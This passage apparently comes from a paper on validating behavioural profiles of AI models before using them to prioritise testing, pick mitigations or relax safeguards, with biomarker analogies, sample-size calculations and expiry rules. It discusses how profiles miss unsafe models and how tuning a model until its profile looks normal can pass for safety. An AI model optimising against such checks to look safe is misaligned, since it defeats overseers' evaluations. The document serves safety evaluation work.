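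| Prioritizing: deciding which systems to test first | Forecasts of conduct in realistic tasks, on model families that played no part in building the rule | Finds more failures than random selection or a simple rule with the same amount of testing | A change of model, prompt, tools or reasoning setting, until a recheck |
| Choosing a mitigation: deciding between two named options | Both options tried on copies of each model, with whole families held out | Following the profile gives better results than using the best single option everywhere | The same changes, or a change to either mitigation |
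| Relaxing a safeguard or approving release | Direct measurement of harmful conduct under deployment conditions, and a comparison of decisions with and without the profile | Higher net benefit than keeping the safeguard on every system, and a confidence limit on missed harm below a preset maximum | Any of these changes, or a fixed date; the safeguard then returns |

Exploration needs the least evidence because nobody changes a system based on the result. The checks on fitting and reliability still matter, because without them researchers will spend time explaining a parameter that only reflects a cap or a prompt format. A profile that passes these checks supports a claim about one game, such as that a model rarely switches after a loss, but not a claim about safety.

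When a profile only sets the order of testing, every system still gets the standard tests, so a miss just delays the discovery of a problem. The profile in the example would be valuable here, because testing its 35 flagged models finds 8 unsafe ones, while testing 35 at random finds 3.5 on average. The comparison should also include a simpler alternative, such as starting with models whose predecessors failed.

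Testers should also examine a random sample of the models that pass, because otherwise they won't learn what the profile misses. In the example, checking 20 of the 65 gives them about an even chance of finding at least one of the two unsafe models.

The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group says that anyone who claims a biomarker predicts which treatment works better should specify the treatments compared. This requirement is also useful for profiles used to choose a mitigation. Evidence that a profile helps a developer choose between a new prompt and a particular steering vector does not show that it helps with decisions about fine-tuning. The developer should also compare the resources needed for the profile with those needed to try both options on copies of the system. If the profile fails, the developer should use the option with the best average result.

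Relaxing a safeguard needs much stronger evidence, partly because a better score may not mean safer behavior. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group describes an example from medicine. After a heart attack, people with more than ten premature heartbeats an hour have a higher risk of sudden death. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trials, three drugs substantially reduced these extra beats but markedly increased deaths. A developer who fine-tunes a model until its profile looks normal could likewise mistake a better score for safer behavior, especially if the training used the profile itself.

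The developer has to measure harmful conduct directly and in large samples. Showing with 95% confidence that a profile misses fewer than 5% of unsafe systems would require testing it on 59 independent unsafe systems without a single miss. Few developers have that many. They can create unsafe models on purpose, but a profile that catches those may still miss problems that arise naturally.

Comparing deployed copies with and without the safeguard also takes a lot of data. Suppose harm occurs in 1 of every 10,000 tasks with the safeguard, and the developer wants to rule out an increase to 2 in 10,000. If removing the safeguard makes no difference, a study with 80% power needs about 157,000 tasks for each version. That is feasible for a popular chatbot but not for a specialized tool with few users. The developer should run such a study only where any harm would be small and reversible. For catastrophic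 harms, a good profile should never be the sole reason to remove a safeguard.

Adding a safeguard requires less evidence. If the safeguard imposes little burden and the possible harm is serious, a developer can reasonably add it based on a profile that is good enough only for prioritizing. Calculating the net benefit shows when this is worthwhile.

Profiles need firm expiry rules because a new reasoning setting or an added tool can change a model's behavior considerably, as happened with DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1. But the developer does not have to repeat the whole validation after every prompt edit. For a shorter recheck, the developer could rerun the game with several wordings and compare the profile's forecasts with the model's behavior on a fixed number of realistic tasks. The earlier evidence still counts if the results stay within limits set beforehand. Otherwise, the profile returns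 to exploratory use until someone validates it again.

### Whether such standards are too slow

Developers can object that they replace models within months, so a profile would expire before anyone finished validating it. This is a serious problem for the more demanding uses. A company that releases a major model every two months would take more than five years to collect the 34 independent models needed to detect the 10-point interaction in the earlier example. Waiting also does harm if the safeguard blocks a lot of legitimate work.

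Part of the answer is to validate one measuring procedure across many models instead of starting again with each one. A developer can keep a library of old models with known failures, settle on a decision rule, and apply it to every new release before seeing how the release behaves, so that each release serves as a held-out test. Several developers could also pool their results. A developer that only needs to choose mitigations for fine-tuned versions of a single base model can produce dozens of cases in weeks. Copies of a model can also run thousands of tasks in parallel, whereas in PReDicT it took eight weeks to find out whether a patient had responded.

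In its June progress report, METR (2026) describes periodic assessments of a whole company as much more promising for misalignment risk than checking a single model at its public release. Regular assessments would also give developers a natural time to renew or withdraw a profile.

If models change too quickly for evidence from one generation to apply to the next, the profile cannot yet justify removing a safeguard. The developer can keep releasing models with the safeguard in place and use the profile to decide what to test first. Faster replacement makes old evidence less relevant, which is a reason to rely more on direct tests of the current system rather than accept a weaker forecast.
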